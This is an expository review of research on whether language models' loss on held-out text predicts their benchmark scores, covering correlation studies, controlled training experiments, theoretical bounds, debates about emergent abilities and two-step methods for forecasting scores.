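| HellaSwag | choose the sensible continuation | web pages | −0.881 |
| ARC-Challenge | school science questions | web pages | −0.913 |
| NaturalQuestions | questions from web searches | web pages | −0.925 |
| TriviaQA | trivia questions | web pages | −0.951 |
| MMLU | exam questions in many subjects | web pages | −0.890 |
| HumanEval | write short Python functions | Python code | −0.903 |
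| MBPP | basic Python exercises | Python code | −0.916 |
| DS-1000 | data-science code | Python code | −0.946 |
| GSM8K | school word problems | mathematics papers | −0.922 |
| MATH | competition problems | mathematics papers | −0.899 |
| SAT-Math | college admission test | mathematics papers | −0.933 |
| MMLU-Math | mathematics part of MMLU | mathematics papers | −0.916 |

The correlation with the average score in each area was −0.935 for knowledge, −0.937 for coding and −0.953 for mathematics. For the average of all 12 benchmarks, which was available only for the general models, it was −0.93. Those models' scores typically lay about 3 percentage points from the line, which is a small error because rewording a prompt can change a benchmark score by several points.

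One of two decisions that made the correlations stronger was to leave the three Qwen models out of the mathematics fit. For each benchmark question, the researchers averaged the surprisal of the 20% of tokens to which a model gave the lowest probability. An unusually low average suggests that the question was in the model's training data. The Qwen models had far lower averages than the others on GSM8K and MATH, and they also scored higher than their loss predicted. With them included, the published scores give a correlation of about −0.89 instead of −0.95. The exclusion is reasonable, but it means the −0.95 figure applies only to models that pass this check.

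The second decision concerned MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Evaluators usually show a model the question with its lettered options. In the main experiment, the model saw only the question, and the option it assigned the highest probability as a continuation counted as its answer. With the usual format, the correlation with loss weakens from −0.89 to about −0.66 on the published scores. The Yi and Qwen models gain between 15 and 23 points from seeing the options, while Falcon-7B drops from 42% to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers suspect that some developers trained their models on multiple-choice questions. Loss on web pages did not predict how well each model could use the format.

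### A straight line or a curve?

Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) re-examined the result for programming in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* In a preliminary test on newer code models, they found no clear correlation between loss and the average score on the same three Python benchmarks. They suspected that the benchmarks were too narrow and that the scores partly measured something other than programming ability. Some base models write correct code in a format that the marking program can't read, while others were trained on exercises in the benchmarks' style.

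They therefore changed the experiment in three ways. They used nine benchmarks that cover several programming languages and test repairing, explaining and reasoning about code as well as writing it. They measured loss on 3,900 new files in nine languages, about 17 million characters, from GitHub repositories created between May and November 2024. They also trained every model briefly on the same 4,995 examples before testing it, a step they call format annealing. The examples came from sources the models had probably already seen, so they were meant to teach the answer format without adding knowledge. Training stopped once only 1% of a model's answers to a test set were empty. This step reduced StarCoder2-3B's empty answers on that set from 136 to one.

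Across models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, Xuyang and colleagues found that the logarithm of the combined score fell close to a straight line when plotted against loss, with a correlation of −0.956. They got the same correlation on a second, private collection of code. In this relationship, equal reductions in loss multiply the score by the same factor rather than adding the same number of points.

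A curve can look like a straight line when the models cover a narrow range. Suppose every reduction of 0.05 bits per character multiplies the score by 1.5, and a model with a loss of 0.40 scores 10%. Models with losses of 0.35, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20 will then score 15%, 22.5%, 34% and 51%. A straight line from the first model to the last predicts 30% in the middle, where the true score is 22.5%, so the curve is easy to see. But if all the models have losses between 0.20 and 0.25, a straight line is never wrong by more than about one point, and benchmark scores are too noisy to reveal an error that small. Xuyang and colleagues suggest that the earlier study's results fell on a straight line because its models covered only the end of such a curve.

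The evidence for this explanation is mixed. In the later study, the typical error was 0.057 for the logarithmic fit and 0.115 for the linear fit, but these are not directly comparable because the first is measured on the logarithm of the score and the second apparently on the score itself. The earlier study's coding scores run from 8.5% to 52%, which is not a narrow range. Taking logarithms of those 28 published scores leaves the correlation almost unchanged at −0.94, so the earlier data fit either shape equally well.

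The logarithmic curve cannot continue indefinitely either. In the example above, two more reductions of 0.05 would take the score from 51% to 114%. Any real curve has to flatten as it nears 100%, and most also have to flatten at the low end, where weak models are guessing. A line or a logarithmic curve can describe the part in between, but neither is reliable for predicting the scores of models well outside the range of the data.

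The combined score also fit noticeably better than the score for any of the four types of task alone. The scatter was widest for code repair, where the test cases were few and hard. The relation was weaker for SQL, a database language, than for Python, and there was hardly any relation on McEval, a benchmark of many programming languages. Some models scored very low on McEval because they continued their answers with long stretches of repetition or meaningless characters.

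### Experiments with controlled training

Released models differ in many ways, so a correlation across them can't show what would happen if a developer changed only one thing. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, kept the architecture and the source of the training text fixed. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on samples of different sizes from one collection, Dolma-3. Some models were trained on each document once, and others on the same documents up to 64 times. A third group was trained on the documents together with up to 16 paraphrases of each, written by another small model.

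Qin and colleagues compared each model's bits per byte (BPB) on held-out documents with two kinds of benchmark result. The first was accuracy on five tests of reading and common sense. The second was gold-answer BPB, the bits per byte of a benchmark's correct answer, given the question. They used it for benchmarks such as GSM8K and HumanEval, which small models almost never answer correctly. Gold-answer BPB improves when a model assigns the correct answer a higher probability, even if its accuracy is still zero.

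For both kinds of result, the runs fell on a single curve. A small model trained on a lot of text and a larger one trained on less got about the same benchmark results if they had the same loss, whether the extra training text was new, repeated or paraphrased. This also held for each benchmark separately.

The accuracy result is more informative than the gold-answer BPB result, because gold-answer BPB is itself a log-loss and would be expected to follow another log-loss fairly closely. The experiment also shows why released models scatter more. Loss accounts for nearly all the differences in benchmark results when the training text comes from one source and the architecture is fixed, but models from different developers can have the same loss and different strengths. The largest model here had only 600 million parameters, so the experiment doesn't show whether the single curve continues at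 the scale of current systems.

Even in a controlled experiment, loss may not rank models correctly when their results are close. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models of 150 million parameters repeatedly on the same 75 million tokens. With ordinary training, the loss on new text was lowest after 16 passes and then rose as the model memorised its data. To delay this, they replaced some input tokens with random ones, reversed the order of some texts, or sometimes asked the model to predict a token up to five places ahead. They then tested eight of the models on five benchmarks.

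| Training | Loss (per token) | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.000 | 41.0% |
| Reversed texts | 3.910 | 42.5% |
| 15% random tokens, later targets | 3.909 | 41.2% |
| 15% random tokens, reversed texts | 3.884 | 41.2% |
| Later targets | 3.870 | 43.3% |
| 15% random tokens | 3.826 | 42.5% |
| Reversed texts, later targets | 3.824 | 42.1% |
| 5% random tokens, reversed texts, later targets | 3.792 | 42.9% |

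All seven altered models had a lower loss and a higher accuracy than the ordinary one. But the most accurate model had only the fourth-lowest loss. Across the eight models, the correlation between loss and accuracy is about −0.64, and without the ordinary model it is −0.46.

This is weak evidence against the use of loss, because the accuracies barely differ from chance. Three of the five benchmarks offer two options per question and two offer four, so random guessing would score about 40% on average. The most accurate model's lead over the model with the lowest loss comes entirely from COPA, where they scored 60% and 58%. On the other four benchmarks, both average about 39.1%. For this reason, Chen and colleagues treat the loss as their main measure and the benchmarks only as supporting evidence. At this scale, the loss can detect improvements that the benchmarks are too noisy to confirm.

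### Why should better prediction help?

*A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) offers a theoretical explanation of why better next-word prediction should help with one kind of task, sorting texts into categories. It proposes that many such tasks can be rewritten as sentence completions. To find out whether a film review is favourable, for example, one can add "This movie is" to the end and compare the probabilities of words such as "good" and "boring". A model with accurate next-word probabilities therefore already has most of the information it needs to classify the review.

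They describe this with a simple classifier, which multiplies the probability of each possible next word by a weight and adds up the results. For reviews, "good" might have a positive weight, "boring" a negative one and most words a weight of zero. A positive total means the review is favourable. They call a task natural if such a classifier does well when it has the true next-word probabilities. They measure how natural a task is with two numbers, the classifier's average error with the true probabilities (τ) and the size of the largest weight it needs (B). B is small if the words useful for the task are likely to come next, which is why adding "This movie is" helps.

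Now suppose that a model's excess loss, averaged over all text, is ε nats per token, and that γ measures how much of that text resembles the task. If film reviews are a thousandth of the text, γ is 0.001. Saunshi and colleagues prove that a classifier using the model's probabilities can achieve

error ≤ τ + √(2B²ε / γ).

The proof has three steps. First, replacing the true probabilities p with the model's probabilities q changes the classifier's total by at most B times the sum of the differences |q(w) − p(w)|. Second, Pinsker's inequality bounds the square of this sum by twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the excess loss at that position. The squared change in the total is therefore at most 2B² times the excess loss. Third, the average excess loss on the task's texts is at most 1/γ times the average over all text, a limit reached when the model makes all its errors on the task's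 texts. Combining these bounds and taking the square root gives the second term.

The formula gives a reason why a lower loss should help, but it guarantees very little in practice. Error here means a penalty that is 0 for a clearly correct total and 1 for a total of zero. If B is 5 and ε is only 0.01 nats, the second term is 0.71 when all text resembles the task. When only a thousandth of it does, the term is 22, which makes the guarantee useless, because a classifier whose total is always zero has an error of only 1. The bound is this loose because it covers the worst case, in which all of the model's excess loss falls on film reviews, making it a thousand times the average there. Saunshi and colleagues expect the excess loss to be more evenly spread in practice, and they prove a stronger version for that case. The proof assumes this even spread, and whether a real model meets that assumption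 matters most for rare subjects.

One test of the idea used GPT-2, a small model from 2019. A classifier given the model's probabilities for at most 30 relevant words labelled sentences from film reviews correctly 82.6% of the time, or 85.4% with a prompt added. When the classifier used all 768 of the network's internal features instead, it reached 87.5% without the prompt and 89.4% with it. So most of the information needed for this task is in the predictions for a few words.

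The theorem gives only an upper limit on the error, so the worse of two predictors may still be the better classifier on a given task. The theorem also does not cover tasks that take many steps, such as writing a program or solving a long problem. The evidence that loss tracks ability in those tasks comes entirely from experiments.

### Comparing two similar models

A correlation of −0.935 across 19 models can still leave a lot of doubt about which of two models will score higher. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* lists the losses and average knowledge scores of its 19 general models in four size groups: 6 to 7, 13 to 15, 30 to 40, and 50 to 72 billion parameters. Readers can use these figures to check how often the model with the lower loss in a pair also has the higher score.

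| Pairs compared | Lower loss goes with higher score |
|---|---|
| Models from different size groups | 124 of 129 (96%) |
| Models from the same size group | 28 of 41 (68%) |
| Of these, both with 50 to 72 billion parameters | 7 of 14 (50%) |

Loss ranked the six largest models no better than chance. The correlation between their losses and their scores is only −0.31, compared with −0.935 for all 19 models. Loss also puts Qwen-14B and Llama-2-13B in the wrong order. Llama-2-13B has a much lower loss on web pages (0.581 against 0.620 bits per character), which should put it about 5 points ahead, but it scores 55.7% and Qwen-14B scores 56.1%.

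The correlation falls because the models in a group have similar losses. A correlation compares the variation that the line explains with the scatter around it. The scatter is about 2 points for any group, but the line explains less variation when the losses are closer together. The average scores of the six largest models all lie between 61.0% and 63.2%, so a small change in the prompts could reorder them. Some benchmarks were also close to their limit. On HellaSwag, all six scored between 83% and 85%.

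On the line fitted to this data, a reduction of 0.01 bits per character goes with a gain of about 1.4 points in the average knowledge score. A typical model lies 1.9 points from the line, so the predicted difference between two models' scores is typically off by about 2.7 points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the model with the lower loss will have the higher score about 70% of the time when the losses differ by 0.01, 85% when they differ by 0.02 and 94% when they differ by 0.03. Measuring the loss more precisely would hardly improve these odds, because the losses varied by only about 0.002 when the researchers repeated the measurement on three random samples of web pages.

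Loss can track benchmark scores closely even among models of similar size, if their losses differ enough. The study's coding results include 11 models with at most 7 billion parameters, some trained mainly on code and others on very little code. Their losses on Python code range from 0.262 to 0.393 bits per character, and their average benchmark scores range from 8.5% to 46.6%. The correlation between loss and score in this group is −0.95, slightly stronger than for all 28 models with coding results.

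That correlation still has a common cause, because training on more code improves both a model's predictions of code and its ability to write programs. Larger models and models with better training data also usually do better on both loss and benchmarks. The correlation is therefore good evidence about models that developers have improved in the usual ways, but weaker evidence about a model whose developer lowered the loss by other means, such as training on text very similar to the test text. That model would not necessarily gain the abilities that normally go with a lower loss. The 19 general models also come from only nine series, and models in one series tend to share training data and methods, so they provide fewer than 19 independent observations.

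### The choice of text

All the strong correlations above come from text that matches the benchmark. The correlation was much weaker between mathematics scores and loss on web pages, and between knowledge scores and loss on code. Smaller mismatches also weaken the correlation. For MMLU, replacing the web pages with textbooks, which are closer to its exam questions, strengthened the correlation from −0.890 to −0.930. Among the coding benchmarks, DS-1000, which tests data science, had the strongest correlation, probably because much of the Python code from GitHub was also for data science.

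Predicting scores on some tasks takes more than one kind of text. In one experiment, models solved the GSM8K word problems by writing short programs, and loss on a mixture of Python code and mathematics papers predicted their scores better than loss on either alone. For the knowledge benchmarks, using more than about 3 million characters of text did not improve the correlation.

If an evaluator tries several texts and keeps the one that correlates best with the benchmark, the correlation will be partly luck. The textbook result is plausible, but the researchers looked for a better match only after MMLU had shown a weaker correlation. A fairer test would be to choose the text first and then see how well it predicts new models' benchmark scores.

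The choice of text can also change which models come out ahead. Yuan, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Information Capacity*, scored 52 open models on five texts. Their measure, which they also call information capacity, is meant to show how efficiently a model uses computation. They take the number of bits a model saves per token compared with the uncompressed text, subtract a constant, and divide by the logarithm of the number of arithmetic operations per token. They choose the constant so that small and large models of the same series get nearly the same value, which lets them rank whole series. These are the ranks of five of the 11 series:

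| Series | Mixed text | English PDFs | Chinese web pages | English web pages | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Hunyuan | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Qwen3 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Llama-3 | 9 | 3 | 11 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemma-3 | 11 | 7 | 9 | 6 | 10 |

Llama-3 ranks third on both English texts but last on Chinese, which may be partly due to its tokenizer. Savings per token are smaller when each token covers less text, so a tokenizer that cuts Chinese into short pieces lowers a model's rank even if the network predicts well. Most of the models also differ much less on English than on Chinese, so a ranking on mixed text depends heavily on how much of the text is Chinese.

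The code samples in this comparison may also favour particular models. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct generated them, and a model may predict text from a closely related model more easily than text written by people. This might partly explain why Llama-3 came second on code. Xuyang and colleagues kept model-written code out of their own test files to avoid such an advantage.

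## Why can an ability appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly?

An ability can appear suddenly for two reasons. A benchmark may give credit only when a model gets many steps right in a row, so steady improvement in each step produces a jump in the score. Or the model may really learn the ability late and fast. Its loss on the relevant text then drops sharply, but that text is too small a part of the test data to noticeably change the average loss. There is evidence for both explanations, and both make benchmark scores harder to forecast than loss.

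### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, described the puzzle in its best-known form. Developers can calculate in advance how far the loss will fall if they increase a model's parameters, training data and computation in the right proportions. The formulas for this, called scaling laws, fitted the measured losses closely over several orders of magnitude. Results on particular tasks were much less regular:

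- GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. The model with 13 billion got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%.
- Gopher models from DeepMind scored below 30% on MMLU at sizes under 6 billion parameters, where guessing gives 25%. The full model, with 280 billion, scored 60%.
- Among Google models that write programs, the share of programs that solved the problem rose from 6% to 13% between 68 and 138 billion parameters, after very little change over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

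Ganguli and colleagues compare predicting a model's abilities to predicting the weather, which is harder for a single day than for a season. Any one task depends on a tiny fraction of a model's predictions, so the loss on those predictions can change quickly while the average loss changes slowly. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model's probability for these tokens rises from 10% to 90%. The loss on them falls from 2.30 to 0.11 nats, but the average over all text falls by only 0.0002 nats, less than a tenth of the typical difference between two training runs of the same small model.

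In 2022, Wei and colleagues called such abilities emergent, meaning that they are absent in smaller models, present in larger ones, and could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They listed 137 of them, according to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025). Some of the abruptness may come from gaps between the available model sizes. In the addition example, the largest GPT-3 model is 13 times the size of the next one, so accuracy could have risen gradually between those sizes.

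### All-or-nothing marking

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that most of the jumps come from how researchers mark the answers. Many benchmarks use exact match, which gives a point only if every token of the answer is right. If a model gives each correct token a probability p, and the answer has n tokens, the chance of an exact match is about pⁿ. Because the loss per token in nats is ln (1/p), this equals exp(−n × loss). For an answer of ten tokens, the figures are:

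| Probability of each correct token | Loss per token (nats) | Expected wrong tokens | Chance of an exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 3.0 | 3% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.0 | 35% |
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 74% |

The first model looks almost incapable of the task and the third looks competent, even though the first already gets 70% of tokens right. If the answer were one token long, the three models would score 70%, 90% and 97%, and the ability would not appear emergent. The formula treats the tokens as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is untrue, but it reproduces the shape of the published curves.

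They tested the explanation on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the outputs by exact match, accuracy on longer answers jumped suddenly as the models got larger. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer. By this measure, the models improved smoothly with size.

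Small tests make an ability seem to appear more suddenly than it does. A model that can solve 0.3% of problems has a 74% chance of solving none in a test of 100, which gives it a reported accuracy of zero. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more test problems, all four models scored above chance, even when only exact matches counted as correct.

Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks on which other researchers had labelled emergent abilities by hand. Over 92% of the labelled cases came from two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that is 1 if the right option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. This grade can also turn a small change into a large one. In a question with two options, a rise from 49% to 51% for the right option takes the grade from 0 to 1. For LaMDA, a Google model series, the jumps disappeared when they replaced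 the grade with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the true outcome.

This explains many jumps in published graphs, but the jumps still matter. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, and a program with one wrong token may not run, so exact match often reflects what a user needs better than edit distance does. The argument also assumes that the loss on the task's own answers falls smoothly. Scaling laws establish a smooth fall only for the average loss over broad text. The edit distances support the assumption for arithmetic in GPT-3, but it may not hold for every task.

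*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) provides a counterexample by comparing models that differ only in their random seed. The models learned addition and were tested on numbers of lengths they had not practised. Instead of an all-or-nothing metric, the researchers used the highest loss on any single token of the answer, which changes continuously as the model's probabilities change. The results still fell into two separate clusters, so the choice of metric alone can't explain the split. Models with some seeds had learned a much better method than models with others, and a graph based on one run per size could show a jump at whichever size happened to get a good seed.

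### Loss thresholds

Some abilities also seem to begin at a particular loss. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained three models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens each. All three used the same architecture, tokenizer and mixture of English and Chinese text. The researchers saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and tested the copies on 12 benchmarks, six in each language. Copies with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size.

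On eight of the benchmarks, which cover trivia, common sense, reading and pronouns, scores rose steadily as the loss fell, with correlations between −0.963 and −0.994. The other four were MMLU, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, the word problems in GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, all three models stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2 per token, then began to improve. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models from scratch on at most 500 billion tokens each, which stayed close to chance on the same four benchmarks.

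To test whether the marking had caused the threshold, they rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability of the correct option also stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score improved earlier, but a model can improve its Brier score without knowing any answers. On questions with four options, a model that always puts all its probability on the first option averages 1.5, because it scores 0 on a quarter of the questions and 2 on the rest. A model that gives every option 25% is still guessing, but it scores (3/4)² + 3 × (1/4)² = 0.75. Before the threshold, the models did no better than 0.75.

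Du and colleagues therefore define an ability as emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. Measured so that chance level is zero, performance at loss L is

f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise,

where η is the threshold and f rises as the loss falls. This definition includes the older one based on size. With a fixed amount of training text, the scaling law for a model with N parameters is

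L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α,

where L∞ is the limit for very large models, and N₀ and α are constants. Setting L(N) equal to η gives the size at which the ability should appear:

N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α).

If α is 0.34, an ability whose threshold is half as far above the limit as another's requires a model nearly eight times as large. A smaller model can cross the same threshold by training on more text. This helps explain why LLaMA-13B outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU.

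Du and colleagues point out that the figure of 2.2 applies only to this tokenizer and this mixture of text. The evidence is also narrow, because the four benchmarks, though in two languages, cover only exam questions and school word problems. The researchers used continuous metrics only for the exam questions, and both metrics measure only the choice among the options. A model could have been gradually getting better at predicting the words of a correct explanation without any change in these metrics. The multiple-choice format alone probably doesn't explain the late improvement, since scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start. Du and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how hard the questions are.

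The two positions are less opposed than they seem, because they concern different losses. Schaeffer and colleagues show that a smooth fall in the loss on a task's answers can produce a sharp rise in the score. Du and colleagues show that performance on some tasks can stay flat while the average loss over all text keeps falling. The average can fall for a long time because the model is improving on other text.

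### How separate skills could add up to a smooth curve

If a model learns many abilities at different times, and each one lowers the loss slightly, the total loss could still appear to fall smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) develop this idea into a theory in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that knowledge and skills come in discrete units, called quanta, which a network either has or lacks. They also assume that networks learn the most useful units first, and that how often text requires each unit follows a power law. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) also sets out these last two assumptions.

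To see how this produces a smooth curve, rank the units by frequency and suppose that the k-th one is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−1.3). Suppose also that learning any unit removes the same amount of loss wherever text needs it. After a network has learned the first n units, the excess loss that remains is proportional to

Σ k^(−1.3) for all k > n, which is about n^(−0.3) / 0.3.

The remaining excess therefore halves with every tenfold increase in n. With these numbers, about 21% of the original excess remains after 100 units, 11% after 1,000 and 5% after 10,000. Learning the 500th unit would take the model from failing to succeeding on a task that needs only that unit, but it removes less than 0.01% of the original excess, so a graph of total loss would show no step.

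Michaud and colleagues confirmed the prediction on artificial datasets built from separate tasks. For real language models, they sorted predictions into groups that might each depend on one skill. They did this using gradients, the directions in which training on a given token would adjust the network's parameters. The group sizes roughly followed a power law with the exponent the theory requires, though they call this result tentative.

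According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory accurately predicts the gain from more parameters but usually underestimates the gain from more training. If the time needed to learn a unit is inversely proportional to its frequency, then in the example above a network has learned about t^(1/1.3) units after t training steps, and the excess falls as t^(−0.23). Ten times as much training would therefore reduce the excess by a factor of 1.7. A network with ten times as many parameters might hold ten times as many units, which would reduce the excess by a factor of 2. *Physics of Skill Learning* also proposes a rival, the Domino model, in which the exponents for parameters and training are equal. This seems closer to published results, though the paper does not claim that the model fully describes them. The theory's assumption about order may also be stricter than necessary, since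 *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* suggests that networks could sometimes learn units out of order without disturbing the overall curve.

Arora and Goyal start from the excess loss instead. They take a published scaling law for Chinchilla models, in which the loss is

L = 1.61 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

for N parameters and D training tokens. The constant is the floor and the other two terms are the excess. A model with 10 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens has a loss of about 2.11, of which 0.50 is excess. Increasing both numbers tenfold lowers the loss to 1.86, a drop of only 12%, but the excess falls to 0.25, about half of what it was. On their view that misunderstandings show up in the excess, this is a large gain in ability.

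In their theory, each piece of text requires a random combination of skills, and short multiple-choice questions inserted into the text can test whether a model has understood it. A model's competence at a skill is the share of these questions it answers correctly in texts that require the skill. The central assumption is that the model's average loss on the questions closely tracks its excess loss on ordinary text. They also assume that the scaling laws hold, without trying to explain them.

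They prove from this that competence at combinations of skills grows almost as fast as competence at single skills. If a model had mastered every skill separately but failed whenever a text required four of them together, its excess loss would be high. A low excess loss therefore implies that the model can handle most combinations. With 10,000 skills there are about 400 trillion combinations of four, far more than any training text could contain, so the model must have learned to handle many that it never saw.

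In Michaud and colleagues' theory, a model learns each unit abruptly, and only the total is smooth. Arora and Goyal expect gradual improvement, which they call slow emergence, and they think most tasks show it on close inspection. Their result assumes that skills mix at random, so it applies to typical skills, and a particular skill could still lag far behind. Michaud and colleagues' assumptions imply such a lag, because the model learns the rarest units last. Neither theory lists the skills, so neither can predict the loss at which a model will learn, for example, three-digit addition.

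Direct evidence would have to come from inside the networks. Berti and colleagues adopt a stricter standard from Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, under which an ability counts as emergent only if researchers can identify a compact internal mechanism that explains it. An abrupt benchmark curve is neither necessary nor sufficient by this standard. Researchers have begun to find such mechanisms for a few abilities, but most of the 137 on Wei and colleagues' list remain untested.

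### Forecasting a score in two steps

Developers want to know how well a large model will do before they pay to train it. They often forecast this in two steps. First, they train a series of small models and fit a curve that predicts gold-answer BPB, the bits per byte of the benchmark's correct answers, from the number of parameters and training tokens. Second, they fit another curve that converts this loss into accuracy, usually an S-shaped logistic curve that starts at chance level, rises and then levels off.

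Suppose that the true curve for a benchmark with four options is

accuracy = 25% + 70% / (1 + exp(10 × (BPB − 0.8))).

| Gold-answer BPB | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1.3 | 25.5% |
| 1.1 | 28% |
| 0.9 | 44% |
| 0.8 | 60% |
| 0.7 | 76% |
| 0.5 | 92% |

If all the small models have losses between 1.1 and 1.3, the first step can work well because the decrease in loss is easy to measure, but the second step can't because the accuracies differ by less than 3 points. With 500 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points. The data would fit a curve that rises at a loss of 0.8 about as well as one that rises at 0.6. To fit the curve for the second step, a developer needs some models that score above chance, possibly from an older or different series.

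Accuracy on multiple-choice questions also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. If a model's probability for the right answer rises from 0.10 to 0.20, that answer's surprisal falls by one bit. But if the probability of a wrong answer rises from 0.08 to 0.25 at the same time, the model goes from choosing correctly to choosing wrongly. Gold-answer BPB reflects only the change in the right answer's probability.

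*Signal and Noise* measures how much developers gain by replacing ordinary scores with gold-answer BPB, using three comparisons across 30 benchmarks. The signal-to-noise ratio divides the spread of scores among similar-sized models by the fluctuation between the last saved copies of a single run. The forecast error is the relative error in predicting a 13-billion-parameter model's result from those of models with up to 1 billion parameters. The ranking test uses models trained on 25 collections of text. It measures how often two models with 150 million parameters rank in the same order as two with 1 billion trained on the same two collections. In each pair of columns below, the first figure is for the ordinary score and the second is for gold-answer BPB.

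| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise: score | BPB | Forecast error: score | BPB | Correct rankings: score | BPB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 4.3% | 0.4% | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 1.4% | 1.0% | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 38.6% | 5.9% | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 11.9% | 1.9% | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| MBPP | 2.0 | 41.8 | 23.6% | 1.0% | 68.3% | 95.3% |
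| SQuAD | 23.8 | 29.0 | 7.6% | 27.8% | 59.7% | 61.7% |
| Jeopardy | 20.2 | 22.6 | 3.5% | 18.6% | 82.0% | 83.0% |
| Average of all 30 | 10.0 | 31.5 | 2.3% | 0.4% | 77.0% | 83.7% |

Gold-answer BPB helps most in mathematics and programming, where small models rarely produce a correct answer. Ranking small models by their GSM8K or Minerva MATH scores was no better than chance. Gold-answer BPB improved the rankings on 90.0% of the benchmarks and lowered the forecast error on 73.3%. The exceptions include SQuAD (a reading test) and Jeopardy (a quiz), where the forecast error grew several times larger. Even small models get some of these questions right, so the ordinary score was already informative.

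The improvement is easy to overstate because the definition of a correct ranking uses the same metric for small and large models. The 90.0% figure for Minerva MATH shows that the loss of small models predicts how larger models rank by loss. It doesn't show that the larger model with the lower loss will solve more problems, which the second step has to establish. The relative errors for loss and accuracy are also on different scales.

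Developers also use gold-answer BPB to check improvements in training. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained models of three sizes, from 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on the same text many times. A revised training method lowered both the loss on new text and the BPB of correct answers on HellaSwag at all three sizes.

### Does the average loss contain enough information?

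Many forecasts start the second step from the average loss on general text, which every developer already measures, rather than from the loss on the benchmark's answers. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) investigated whether averaging discards useful information. They trained a small neural network on 144 runs of language models with up to 1 billion parameters. The network forecast accuracy on 66 tasks during a new run, using the accuracies from the first fifth of that run and the probabilities the language model gave to 256,000 individual tokens of ordinary text.

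On new runs, the network's forecasts were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for a logistic curve fitted to the average loss, even though the researchers gave the curve the true future loss. In predicting which of two runs would end with the higher accuracy, the network was right 76.6% of the time and the logistic curve 63.7%. The network also produced ranges meant to contain 80% of the results, and they contained 77.6%.

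A version of the network given only the earlier accuracies achieved about 90% of this reduction in error, and adding the probabilities of individual tokens produced the other 10%. Adding the average instead gave no benefit and made the forecasts worse on some benchmarks. On HellaSwag, the typical error was 0.92 points without any information on loss, 1.79 with the average and 0.51 with the individual tokens.

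So the individual losses contain some information about future abilities that the average loss lacks, but only a modest amount in this experiment. Past accuracy was the better guide, but a forecaster has it only after training has begun and only on tasks where the model scores above chance. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about predicting an ability that has not yet appeared. It also covered only classification tasks, and Hu and colleagues note that results may differ for tasks in which a model writes out an answer.

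### How often do forecasts fail?

Averaging over several benchmarks does not reliably make forecasts more accurate. In *Signal and Noise*, the forecast from ordinary scores was off by 2.3% for the average of all 30 benchmarks, but by 46.0% for the average of the six mathematics benchmarks and 29.5% for the average of the four programming benchmarks. Some single benchmarks, such as HellaSwag at 1.4%, had smaller forecast errors than the overall average.

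*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) examined individual tasks using models from two earlier studies. Even when the training text and the text used to measure loss stayed the same, most tasks had no predictable relation between loss and performance. Performance on some tasks got worse before it improved, on others it showed no trend, and on others it stayed flat and then rose suddenly. A relation found in one experiment could also disappear when either text changed. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), citing research by Lourie and colleagues, puts the share of tasks that scale reliably as low as 39%.

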